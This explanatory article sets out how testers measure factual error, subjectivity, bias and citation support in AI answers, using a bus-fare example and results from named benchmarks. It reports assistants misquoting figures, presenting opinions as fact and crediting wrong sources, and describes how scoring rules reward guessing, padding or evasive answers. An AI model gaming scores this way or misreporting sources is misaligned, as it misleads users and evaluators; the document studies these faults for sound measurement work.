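# Measuring bias, subjectivity and factual error in AI answers against designated reliable sources

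## What is measured, and against what

An AI model's answer can be false (factual error), present an opinion as a fact (subjectivity), or lean towards one side of a dispute (bias). To measure any of these faults, testers need something to compare the answer with. Most often they use a designated source, which is a document or set of sources that someone with authority over the test has declared acceptable as evidence. The score then depends on the source as well as the model, so a low score can result from a bad answer or a bad source.

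### How models answer and how testers score them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by repeating this prediction. When it works from memory, it uses only what it retained from training. Developers can also include documents in the model's input with the question, or connect the model to a search engine so that it can fetch pages itself, a process called retrieval. The model still writes the answer by prediction, so a correct document in the input makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

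*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested these routes separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 56% of the memory questions and 78% of the web-search questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 31% and 73% correctly. The two tests used different questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to what search adds, and newer models have since replaced both. Still, an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which route the model used.

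A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and the grader is the person or model that applies the rule. For short factual questions, the grader needs only an answer key. Cheng and colleagues ask for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene and accept anything from 203 to 206 °C. Longer answers need a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people write down the essential facts, and counted an answer as accurate only if it covered those facts and contradicted nothing. A reference standard is whatever the grader scores an answer against, which can be an answer key, a rubric, a document, a set of sources or a panel of people.

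A long answer usually mixes good statements with bad ones, so testers often split it into single statements, called claims, that a grader can check one at a time. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) use a strict version, in which each claim is one clause that expresses one verifiable proposition, with names in place of pronouns so that it makes sense alone. The grader marks each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it, or not found in it. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has described similar tools that isolate every claim an AI system makes and use a model to check it against the cited material.

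Model graders are cheap and consistent, but they make mistakes. In its best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The network, a group of ten governments and government bodies, also warns that the decision to automate can skew a test towards whatever a machine scores easily. That warning is relevant here because a machine can catch a wrong number much more easily than a slant.

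### A worked example

Suppose a city's transport department publishes a report on a cut in bus fares, stating that the fare fell from 3.00 to 2.40 and ridership rose 8%. The drivers' union opposes the cut, and passenger groups support it. Someone gives the report to a model and asks how the cut has gone. The model answers that the fare fell from 3.00 to 2.40, that ridership rose 12%, that the cut was "a reckless gamble", and that the drivers' union opposes it, without mentioning the passenger groups.

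| Part of the answer | What the report contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The fare fell from 3.00 to 2.40 | The same figures | Correct |
| Ridership rose 12% | A rise of 8% | Factually wrong |
| The cut was "a reckless gamble" | No such judgement | Unattributed opinion |
| The drivers' union opposes the cut | The union's opposition | Attributed opinion |
| No mention of passenger groups | Their support for the cut | Slanted omission |

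The two figures are easy to check, but the grader also needs a rule for statements that the report implies without stating. Under the instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), one model grader may pass a sentence only if the source document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. By that rule, "the fare fell by a fifth" passes, but "fare revenue fell by about 14%" probably fails. The arithmetic is right (0.80 × 1.08 = 0.864), but it assumes that every passenger pays the full fare, which the report does not establish. The grader must also fail a sentence when in doubt. A more lenient rule would give the model being graded a better score.

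"A reckless gamble", by contrast, is subjective. Subjective statements express opinion, evaluation or feeling, which evidence cannot settle, and no ridership figure could show whether the cut was reckless. Since the department made no such judgement, the model also editorialised, meaning that it added a point of view that its source does not contain. In real answers, the opinion often does come from the source, but the assistant omits the attribution. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of assistants' mistakes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), includes an answer in which Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. This was the opinion of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in the interview that Copilot used as its source.

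When an answer attributes an opinion to someone, a grader can check whether that person or organization holds it. The sentence about the drivers' union is correct if the union opposes the cut, whether or not its reasons are good. A wrong attribution is therefore a factual error. In the Toolkit's example, Google's Gemini listed SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, among the critics of Viktor Orbán, but SVT had only reported on the criticism.

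The missing passenger groups are the hardest part to score, because the answer contains no sentence about them for a grader to check. Bias is a systematic slant towards one side in what an answer says, leaves out, emphasises or refuses. Every short answer leaves out most things, so a tester needs a way to tell a slanted omission from ordinary brevity. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) proposes listing the parties with a stake in the matter and comparing reports. An article shows bias by omission if it leaves out a party that other articles include. Omitting the passenger groups meets that test, but omitting a paragraph in the same report about repainting bus stops would not. One slanted answer is only a sign of bias in the model, and a tester would want to see the same slant across many answers before calling it systematic.

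### One fault without the others

An answer can have any one of these faults without the other two. Correcting the ridership figure and deleting "a reckless gamble" would leave only true sentences about the fare cut, with the one opinion properly attributed. The answer would still be slanted, because it mentions the cut's opponents but not its supporters. Lai and colleagues study this kind of bias, which can consist entirely of accurate claims. Attributing opinions does not prevent it either. In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) marked up slanted passages in 300 American news articles and distinguished loaded wording from facts that sway the reader. Such facts accounted for 72% of the passages, and nearly half of those were inside quotations.

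An answer is false but neutral if it gives the incorrect 12% figure, reports the views of both the union and the passenger groups, and offers no judgement of its own. An answer with the right figures would be subjective but still fair if it added, "The lower fare is a welcome relief for passengers, and the drivers' objections deserve to be taken seriously." Both clauses are evaluations that no evidence could settle, and together they favour neither side.

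The faults in an answer can favor different sides. In the original answer, the wrong figure exaggerates the growth in ridership, which favors the fare cut, while the opinion and the omission both count against it. A tester who assumed that errors reveal a model's bias would draw the wrong conclusion from the 12%.

The EBU study behind the Toolkit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), scored the faults separately for this sort of reason. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that four free assistants gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers, accuracy in 20%, missing context in 14%, opinion presented as fact in 6% and editorialising in 6%. These assistants are well out of date, so the rates are no guide to present ones. But the rates are still useful as evidence that the faults, though separable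 in principle, tend to occur together. They add up to 77%, yet only 45% of answers had any significant problem, so a faulty answer had on average about 1.7 of the five.

What the grader sees determines which of these problems a test can detect. A grader with the instructions in *Averaging Bias* receives one sentence and one document. It can catch the 12%, and it should mark "a reckless gamble" as unsupported by the source, but it would not distinguish an opinion from an invented fact. It cannot detect the problem with the passenger groups, because that requires the whole answer and some account of what a fair one would have included. People also find slant harder to agree on than facts. Lai and colleagues asked annotators whether two news sources stated the same fact, and pairs of annotators agreed 83.5% of the time. Agreement on whether a fact slanted the story was only moderate, at 0.46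 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Truth and agreement with a source

So far the transport report has served as the standard of truth. Researchers use separate terms for agreement with a source and agreement with the facts. In the grading criteria of *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), an answer is faithful if it neither contradicts the supplied knowledge nor includes anything a reader could not verify from it, and factual if it does not conflict with established knowledge about the world.

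The two part company as soon as the source is wrong. Suppose the department's passenger counters were faulty, and ridership really did rise 12%. The model's answer has not changed by a word. Its figure is now true of the world, and the report still contradicts it. An answer with the figure of 8% would agree with the report and be false. (The model may have hit on 12% by accident, and neither score would reveal that.)

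Real sources mislead in this way mostly because they go out of date. In one example from the Toolkit, Copilot answered a question about NATO in 2025 by saying that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. In another example, from May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited reported his death and named his successor, Leo XIV. That answer was both false and unfaithful to its source. The Toolkit files both cases under accuracy, but Copilot needed a newer source, whereas ChatGPT's error could have been avoided by using the page it cited.

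One model can be better than another at recalling facts but worse at answering from a supplied document. On Cheng and colleagues' memory test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63%. On their test of long answers drawn only from a supplied document, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher, 74% to 69%, a gap larger than the margins of error.

Many tests measure only agreement with a source, which is the right measure for some purposes. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) studies input that may conflict with what a model has learned. Its model graders score each text from 1 to 5 on how closely it follows the supplied data, with lower scores for omissions and unsupported additions. A company that wants a summary of its own contract needs this faithfulness, because the summary should follow the contract even if the terms are unwise. But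 a resident who wants to know whether more people are taking the bus needs the truth, and testing an answer against a report can establish that only as far as the report is right.

The obvious source on the fare cut is the transport department, but it made the cut and may want it to look like a success. The drivers' union could offer its own count. Sources are sometimes chosen for reasons other than reliability. For their memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers a Wikipedia page confirms, and they picked Wikipedia because it probably forms a large part of every model's training data.

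Cheng and colleagues told their annotators to mark an answer as inaccurate if reliable online material contradicted it, or if the topic was in dispute, with evidence on both sides. They dropped the question unless a simple correction could fix the problem. This keeps inaccurate and disputed answers out of the answer key, but it also leaves the benchmark with hardly any questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether the fare cut was reckless. People can accept every figure in the report and still disagree about that because they weigh the drivers' and passengers' interests differently, and a better ridership count would not settle the disagreement.

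## Factual error: checking claims against a reference

A factual error is a claim that conflicts with the facts, but a grader can judge this only by whether the claim contradicts the reference standard. Three other outcomes are easily confused with errors. The first is an unsupported claim, which the grader marks as not found and which may well be true. If the model in the bus example had added that the drivers received training on new ticket machines, and the department's report never mentioned training, a grader could not call the claim false.

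An outdated claim, such as "The fare is 3.00" after the cut, was once true, so whether it is an error depends on the date the question is about. An abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know, makes no claim and so cannot be false, but it doesn't help someone who needed the answer. How often a product should abstain is a policy question, but a test designer still has to decide how to score abstentions, and that decision can change how models rank.

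### Short questions with an answer key

The simplest test asks only questions with one short, settled answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 of them, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules for writing the questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, but "Which city did Barack and Michelle Obama meet in?" passes. A web page had to support the answer, and the answer could not change over time, which keeps outdated claims out of the test.

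The questions also had to be hard, so writers saw four answers from OpenAI's models and could keep a question only if at least one was wrong. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI discarded the question if the two answers disagreed.

A model grader compares each answer with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. If the question is which footballer scored, and an answer gives the right name but adds that a teammate may have scored too, the grader marks it incorrect because the addition contradicts the key, even though it is hedged.

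Even with two people per question, some answer keys were wrong. A third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the grader marked 56 of those answers as wrong. Fifteen were actually right, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and the other 28 were due to faulty questions, so Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 3%. Some questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. On other questions, reputable sources disagree. History.com and Wikipedia, for instance, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

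Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reviewed the SimpleQA questions again and kept 1,000 for *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the cuts were unrelated to wrong answer keys. They removed questions that shared a source page or nearly repeated one another (119 of the originals asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, and surplus questions on over-represented topics. They then started correcting the answer keys for the remaining 1,218 questions.

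The team used several models with search, and the original reference links, to look for conflicting sources. For names, places and dates, they corrected the key where they could and dropped the question if it was ambiguous or the sources gave more than one answer, which removed 101 questions. They dropped another 44 questions with numerical answers because not all the sources were within 5% of the key. Finally, they rewrote exact numbers as ranges. Under the old rule, an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was wrong because the key gives 2,111,578. A count of up to 50 items must still match exactly, but the margin is now about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for most above 10,000.

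The 145 dropped questions are 12% of the 1,218, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. Part of the gap probably arises because Haas and colleagues had favoured hard questions in earlier cuts. A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because the grader marks correct answers as wrong, so any benchmark whose makers select for difficulty will collect wrong keys. Over the repair steps, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model.

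FACTS Parametric, the memory test from Cheng and colleagues, follows the same pattern with 2,104 questions on topics that many users ask about. To make the test hard, the team kept only questions that five freely downloadable models all got wrong. Three people then checked each question and answer. The grader has a fourth label, "unknown", for when it can't determine whether an answer matches the key.

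All of these tests measure memory only. With web search switched on, Haas and colleagues report, models get nearly every SimpleQA Verified question right.

### What a guess is worth

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so the best strategy is always to guess. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% and its GPT-5 scored 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so o3 answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 31% for GPT-5. A user who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones might well prefer GPT-5.

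SimpleQA's headline score, the F-score, is a partial remedy. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. (The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, and it lies closer to the lower one.) GPT-5 has an F-score of 59.7, ahead of o3 at 57.6.

Guessing can still raise the score, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. If c is the share of questions answered correctly and a the share attempted, the F-score simplifies to 2c/(1 + a). An extra guess with probability q of being right adds, on average, 2q to the numerator for every 1 it adds to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever q is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 50% gains on average from any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right.

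Wei and colleagues suggest a fix, which is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. A guess then pays only if q is greater than p/(1 + p). With p = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with p = 9 when it is more than 90% likely. Applying two such penalties to the 2025 results from Haas and colleagues gives the following scores, per 100 questions:

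| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −31.9 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | −43.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | −19.7 | −79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −13.4 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks ninth of the 13 tested models on accuracy, fourth with p = 1 and first with p = 2. But at p = 2, a program that declined every question would score 0 and beat all 13, so a heavy penalty can also produce absurd rankings. No value of p is neutral, because choosing one means deciding how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and that differs greatly between a pub quiz and a question about a drug dose.

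Using a penalty also assumes that a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the models were right much less often than those percentages implied. How often a model repeated an answer was a better guide to whether it was right. When the team asked OpenAI's o1-preview the same question 100 times, the share of runs that gave its most common answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was correct.

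### Long answers split into claims

Few real answers consist of a single name or date. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

Min and colleagues' method, FActScore, became the model for most later claim checking. They asked AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims, which they call "atomic facts", and people corrected the splits. Other people then checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. The score measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version,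 and its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

They made Wikipedia the sole authority on principle as well as for convenience. They believed a checker should test whether a source that users trust supports the claim, rather than whether the claim is true in some global sense. The method rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a given statement, all statements matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but an essay on whether a fare cut was fair would not.

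SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check answers on almost any subject. It also added a step that rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own and another that discards irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted too many claims. It treated "3.2 is a number" as a claim to check, and it split one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place". It also extracted opinions, which no search can verify. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and it reads the surrounding sentences, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 doing the checking.

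FActScore had another gap, which Min and colleagues pointed out themselves. An answer with four safe claims scores 100%, even if the user needed thirty. SAFE addressed this with a measure called F1@K, which VeriScore adopted. Let T be the number of claims that the grader checked, S the number supported, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Then:

- precision = S / T
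- recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer has 20 checked claims, 16 of them supported, and a full answer would have 32, its precision is 16/20 = 0.80 and its recall is 16/32 = 0.50. Its F1 is then 0.80/1.30, or about 0.62. The answer with four safe claims has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 4/32 = 0.125, so its F1 is about 0.22.

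F1 depends on K, which testers have to choose. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers on a subject, whereas *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. If the answer with 20 claims were the median answer on both counts, K would be 20 under the first rule, giving an F1 of 0.80, and 16 under the second, giving 0.89. K also changes when testers add or remove models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rescored one model's biographies with values of K from different groups of models, and its F1 ranged from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29.

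A fixed list of expected facts avoids this. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests answers to citizens' queries, compares a model's claims with the facts in a reference answer. VeriFact, a 2025 method, also builds a set of reference facts for long answers, according to *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). However, someone has to compile the list, and the CitizenQuery test counts a true claim as unsupported if the reference answer omits it.

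None of these calculations measures whether a claim is relevant. Amatya and colleagues took a model trained with a method that others had designed to improve factuality, and asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. The formula used in its training gave this answer a factuality score of 0.93 out of 1. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, the precision of models that write long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general questions.

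Splitting can also change what the grader checks. *CREDENCE* (2026) shows FActScore's splitter turning a statement that people "said they thought" something into a stronger statement about what they believe. An opinion can lose its attribution this way before anyone checks it. A paragraph can also be false as a whole even when each piece is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name that could refer to more than one person. Wikipedia supported every atomic fact, so the paragraph scored 100% even though it would have misinformed a reader.

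Researchers disagree about how much to split. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves simple sentences whole. For a complex sentence, it first checks the links between the people, things and dates mentioned, then writes new, smaller claims only for links that the evidence leaves unresolved. On three test sets, this gave the best average results across five underlying models. *CREDENCE* reports that careful splitting improved checking on all five of its benchmarks, by 0.2 points where the claims were already simple and by 25.8 points on dense scientific claims. Both results, however, suggest that splitting helps with complicated sentences and does little for simple ones.

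A sentence's verdict also depends on how the verdicts on its individual claims are combined. If a sentence contains two supported claims and one contradicted claim, *CREDENCE* would pass it because it goes by the majority. *DeepFact* (2026), which compares several checkers, marks a sentence as contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted.

### When the source doesn't mention a claim

The calculation in the worked example treated all four unsupported claims as false, but few unsupported claims are contradicted by evidence. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against web search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for about 42%, so only 9 of the 144 claims without support conflicted with the evidence. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues combined the contradicted and inconclusive claims under one label,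 "unsupported", for the rest of their experiments. *DeepFact* also combines them.

Suppose that one of the four claims in the example is contradicted and three are not found. The score then depends on what the tester does with the three:

| "Not found" counts as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Dropped from the count | 16/17 = 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
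| Unknown | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.62 to 0.73 |

The range in the last row runs from the case where all three claims are false to the case where all three are true. If testers drop these claims, a model could fill an answer with inventions too obscure for any source to mention without lowering its score. Counting them as false lowers a model's score for correct information that the source doesn't include. Reporting the range shows the uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't give a single number for ranking models, which is probably why few testers do it.

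A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence that the claim is false when the source is more complete. Min and colleagues looked at 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found seven where the only problem was that Wikipedia didn't mention them. One was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). Neither her page nor the film's mentions this, which is fair evidence against the claim, since both probably would if it were true. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. His page doesn't mention this, but that is weaker evidence, because plenty of actors give to charity without Wikipedia recording it.

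A narrower source produces more apparent errors. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for models that write long answers, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Two of the five methods for training models to be more factual scored below the untrained model when checked against the web, but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

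Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So even with the whole web as its source, its precision scores are probably too low.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When a model is told to use only a document the user supplies, any claim that the document doesn't contain is a fault by definition. FACTS Grounding v2, the faithfulness test from Cheng and colleagues, gives a model this instruction with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a request, such as for a summary. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The requests were designed not to need expert knowledge, mathematics or interpretation of an author's intent.

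Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade every answer, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues use two because models tend to favour their own output. They chose these two by comparing candidates' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. Even the chosen graders made many mistakes on those answers.

An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. This is much stricter than FActScore. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 has a factual precision of 0.95 but fails this test. If each claim in a 20-claim answer had a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about two thirds of answers would pass (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67). A pass rate of around 70% therefore does not mean that 30% of the model's claims are wrong.

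Strict grading rewards models for saying as little as possible. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges" that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but the user learns nothing from it. The same two graders also decide whether each answer properly addresses the request, and an evasive answer counts as inaccurate even if it is faithful to the document. This check penalizes uninformative answers, as recall does in F1@K, without needing a value for K, although "properly addresses" gives the graders a lot of discretion.

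### The FACTS scores of December 2025

The memory test and the document test belong to a set of four. The others are a search test, in which all models use the same search engine, and a test on images. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced the set on December 9, 2025, with 3,513 public examples. It held back a further private set so that developers could not train on all of the questions. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies. These are percentages for six of the 15 models in the first results:

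| Model | Overall | Memory | Search | Document | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 76 | 84 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 63 | 64 | 74 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 56 | 78 | 70 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 54 | 59 | 75 | 55 | 26 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51 | 31 | 73 | 62 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49 | 43 | 62 | 50 | 42 |

These results are a year old and are useful mainly as a baseline. Newer models won't necessarily score higher, since GPT-5.1 scored 12 points below GPT-5. The overall score can also hide large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are level overall but 14 points apart on search. Google's models took the top two places on a test that Google wrote and partly graded with its own models. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues tried a mixed panel of graders from three companies and got the same rankings.

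The low scores on images are partly due to another all-or-nothing rule. One answer about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white letters when they were black. In the search test, some questions require several facts in a row, such as one that asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. A reader can't tell from a wrong total alone whether the model found the wrong boxer, misread a page or added incorrectly.

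### Missing facts and failed recall

A wrong answer on a memory test is similarly ambiguous. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, try to separate the two. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten tasks for each. Some tasks give the model a context like the one in which the fact would have appeared during training, without revealing the answer. If the model completes the passage correctly, they count the fact as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model. Other tasks ask for the fact directly, in different wordings and in both directions (for a fact of the form "A is B", they ask for B given A and for A given B). They count the fact as known only if the model can answer across these variations.

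Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, so failed recall explains far more of their errors than missing knowledge does. Models had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Reversed questions were harder when the model had to produce the answer itself, but not when it could pick from a list. Grading open questions against an answer key therefore gives a lower estimate of what a model has stored than a multiple-choice test on the same facts would.

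Letting the models reason before answering, which developers call thinking, cut the failures to 11–12% of facts. Across the models trained to do this, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5–15% of those they had not encoded. Thinking seems to work mostly by helping a model recall facts it has already encoded. Bigger models and more data would do little to reduce errors of this kind, at least for facts in Wikipedia. The study doesn't cover facts that appear in few documents or none, such as last year's bus ridership in one city. For those facts, missing knowledge may still be the main cause of error.

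## Whether a cited source supports the answer

A model that searches the web can also cite a source for each fact, usually with a link after the sentence. Citation support means that the cited source contains the information in the claim. The grader checks only the cited page, even if other pages confirm the claim.

Whether a citation supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. If a model correctly states that the bus fare fell from 3.00 to 2.40 but links to a union page about drivers' pay, the citation does not support the claim. If the transport department reported that ridership rose 8%, a link to its report supports that claim even if the department miscounted.

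### The attribution standard

Most later audits build on a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google. Under this test, a statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source.

In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." The grader has to work out who "he" is and which date the answer refers to. A Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the answer counts as supported, even though the paragraph doesn't state his age. Another example gives 558 minutes as the length of the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, which is the sum of three films' running times.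 This is harder to grade because the grader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, and people differ in such background knowledge.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are true. Their test takes the source as given and leaves its quality to other measures.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test for one of the first audits of AI search engines. They defined two scores:

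- Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to.

An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. For recall, Liu and colleagues count every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

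Some citations support only part of a statement. Such a citation counts towards precision only if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. This rule avoids penalising a model for combining sources. Here is how it works for an answer with 10 statements and 12 citations:

| Statements | Citations on each | What the citations support | Supported statements | Citations that count |
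|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | The whole statement | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | A different half each | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | One the whole, one a half, one nothing | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Both the same half | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| **10** | **12 in total** | | **7** | **8** |

Recall is 7/10, or 70%, and precision is 8/12, or 67%. If each citation had to support its whole statement alone, only six would count and precision would fall to 50%.

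Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. Recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but human raters found its answers the least helpful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so the answer was useless even though the citations were accurate. These results are now dated, since NeevaAI has closed and Microsoft has renamed Bing Chat as Copilot.

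### Broken links and wrong sources

A citation can fail in several ways, and no single check catches them all:

| Failure | In the bus example | How a tester can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented link | An address on the department's website that never existed | Open the link |
| Real page without the claim | The department's report, cited for a claim about driver training | Read the page |
| Wrong outlet credited | One newspaper's interview with the union, credited to another | Find the original |
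| Copy cited | The interview, cited from a portal that reprinted it | Find the original |
| Unused sources | Twenty links below the answer, three of which support something in it | Compare every link with the answer |

Citing a copy of a source instead of the original doesn't lower citation recall or precision, because the copy supports the claim equally well. But the reader may miss a later correction, and the original publisher loses credit and visitors.

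The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested for several of these failures in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. Its researchers took one excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. They then gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link.

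The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, and DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200. *USA Today* had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that fetches web pages, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of one of its articles. ChatGPT also identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper's owner had a licensing deal with OpenAI.

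The 60% comes from a test that asked AI search tools to identify quotations, which few users do. The researchers didn't check whether a cited page supported a claim, so the figure is not the share of AI search answers with bad citations, though people sometimes read it that way. They also ran each query only once. The companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so the rates for individual products are out of date. Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (March 2026) described the problem as "not improving" but gave no new count.

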